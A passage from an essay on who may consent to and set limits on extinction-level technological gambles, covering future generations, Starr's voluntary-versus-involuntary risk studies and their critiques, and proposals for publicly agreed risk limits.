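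People also care about one another's futures. A grandmother who would gamble for her own sake might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that younger people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents, and thinks the two effects roughly cancel out. That may hold if people care only about living relatives, but many also hope for grandchildren and great-grandchildren who haven't been born, and these hopes are all reasons for caution. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that people may have preferences about future generations, but his models leave those preferences out.

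### People who cannot be asked

About a quarter of the people now alive are under 15. Parents can consent to an operation for a sick child, but normally only if it is in the child's interests. A parent with a fatal illness might reasonably accept a 60% risk of death for herself, but it would be a bad risk to take for a healthy child with 60 years left, even if success added 40 years.

Future people can't consent, even through their parents, and they can't complain afterwards. If the gamble fails, they will never exist, and if it succeeds, most of them will exist only because of the changes it made. A rule that applies only after someone objects will therefore never protect them from extinction.

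Kent asks whether the loss, when future generations never exist, falls on those generations, who are deprived of existence, or on us, who are deprived of descendants. He thinks it falls on both, but concedes that each answer raises difficulties. If the loss is ours, living people can speak for themselves, but if it falls on future generations, someone else has to speak for them.

Some governments have appointed a representative for future people. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies and make recommendations but can't veto their decisions. On the total view, such a representative would nearly always ask for a long delay, because a few decades matter little to future people as long as waiting is safe. People now dying would object just as strongly. Appointing a representative therefore doesn't settle how much weight future people's interests should have,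 and giving them votes in proportion to their possible numbers would mean they always outvoted the living.

### Voluntary and involuntary risks

If people tolerate less risk when others impose it, their behaviour might reveal how much less. The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure this in 1969. Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, assumed that societies arrive at acceptable balances of risk and benefit through trial and error. He compared accident records with estimates of how much people benefited from various activities, and suggested that:

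- people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that bring the same benefit
- the acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit
- people seem to use the risk of death from disease as a yardstick for other risks

If the first finding applied to the gamble, the limit on imposed risk would be 1,000 times stricter than the limit on personal risk. Someone who would accept a 2% risk for themselves could impose a risk of only 1 in 50,000 on others.

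The evidence is too weak to support that conversion. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) fitted new curves to Starr's data and found that acceptable risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about six for involuntary ones. A tenfold benefit would then justify 63 times as much voluntary risk, or about a million times as much involuntary risk. The two curves also crossed, so no single ratio could describe the gap between them.

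Starr had only four data points for involuntary risks: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so their position on the graph was arbitrary. For electricity, he estimated a benefit of about $1,000 per person by asking how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen used the value of the industry's output and estimated about $100. Under Starr's cube rule, that difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap he reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

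Starr also used miners' wages as evidence for the cube rule, because more dangerous mines paid more. But miners earn most of their wages for the work itself. When Otway and Cohen subtracted basic pay of $2 an hour, the extra pay rose roughly in proportion to the danger. They accepted that control over a risk and the ability to avoid it probably matter, but thought any exact ratio based on these data would be speculative.

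Other researchers asked people directly. In an early questionnaire, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They generally considered existing risks too high, which casts doubt on Starr's assumption that society had already reached an acceptable balance. But they accepted higher risks where the benefits were greater.

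In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein review this and later studies and find that whether a risk is voluntary is only one of the things that matter to people. People also consider whether it is familiar, controllable, well understood, fairly shared and potentially catastrophic. The more they dread a hazard, the more strictly they want governments to regulate it. Experts mostly judge the same hazards by expected deaths per year. The public and experts could therefore agree on every probability and still choose different limits.

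Surveys about extinction have to distinguish a risk people would accept from one they consider a low priority. The 30% threshold that Coleman and colleagues found was about priorities, and their question did not mention any benefit from taking the risk. The threshold therefore doesn't show that people would accept a 29% risk in return for a cure.

Kent would like to know what people today think of Arthur Compton's reported limit of three in a million on the risk from the atomic bomb tests. The figure apparently caused no controversy when a magazine published it in 1959. The lack of controversy is poor evidence of consent, since readers already knew that the tests had not caused a catastrophe. A better survey would describe the gain and who would receive it, and ask about both gambling now and waiting. Its wording could still affect the answers a great deal, as it did in the experiments on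 Parfit's comparison.

### Who should set the limit

Kent objects to leaving the decision to scientists chosen by the people who run an experiment. Even if those scientists are sincere, their personal standards may differ from those of the public and of experts in risk. He proposes agreeing on risk limits in advance, which would open the debate to experts with no stake in the project. He doesn't expect everyone to agree on one limit, and thinks policy should follow the majority view.

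Agreeing early also means that nobody yet knows who will profit from a particular project, and no laboratory has spent billions on it.

Everyone has a stake in a gamble that risks human extinction, because everyone could die and nearly everyone might benefit from a cure. A fair process can therefore exclude only people with special interests, such as investors or scientists whose careers depend on the project. It also needs people of different ages and incomes, because a panel of wealthy 70-year-olds would have unusual reasons for both boldness and caution.

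Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave others to decide which ones to accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* recounts that he saw letting experts decide as a sign of an autocratic society, and argues that AI companies are now taking over decisions that belong to the public. Starr's division of labour is sensible, but estimating risks is not entirely separate from deciding which ones to accept. An expert who reports only expected deaths leaves out fairness, and one who reports only each person's risk leaves out future generations.

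A majority could vote to take a risk that is a bad bargain for the minority. A vote in one country would also impose the risk on all the others. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous vote in the United States would leave about 96% of the people at risk without a say. An international agreement could represent more of them, but many governments don't represent their own citizens well.

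Kent's proposal could improve on what happens now, even without a perfectly representative body. Governments could publish a limit and the reasons for it before approving a project, and give people outside the project a chance to challenge both. People who disagreed with the limit would still face the risk, but they would have had a chance to change the decision.
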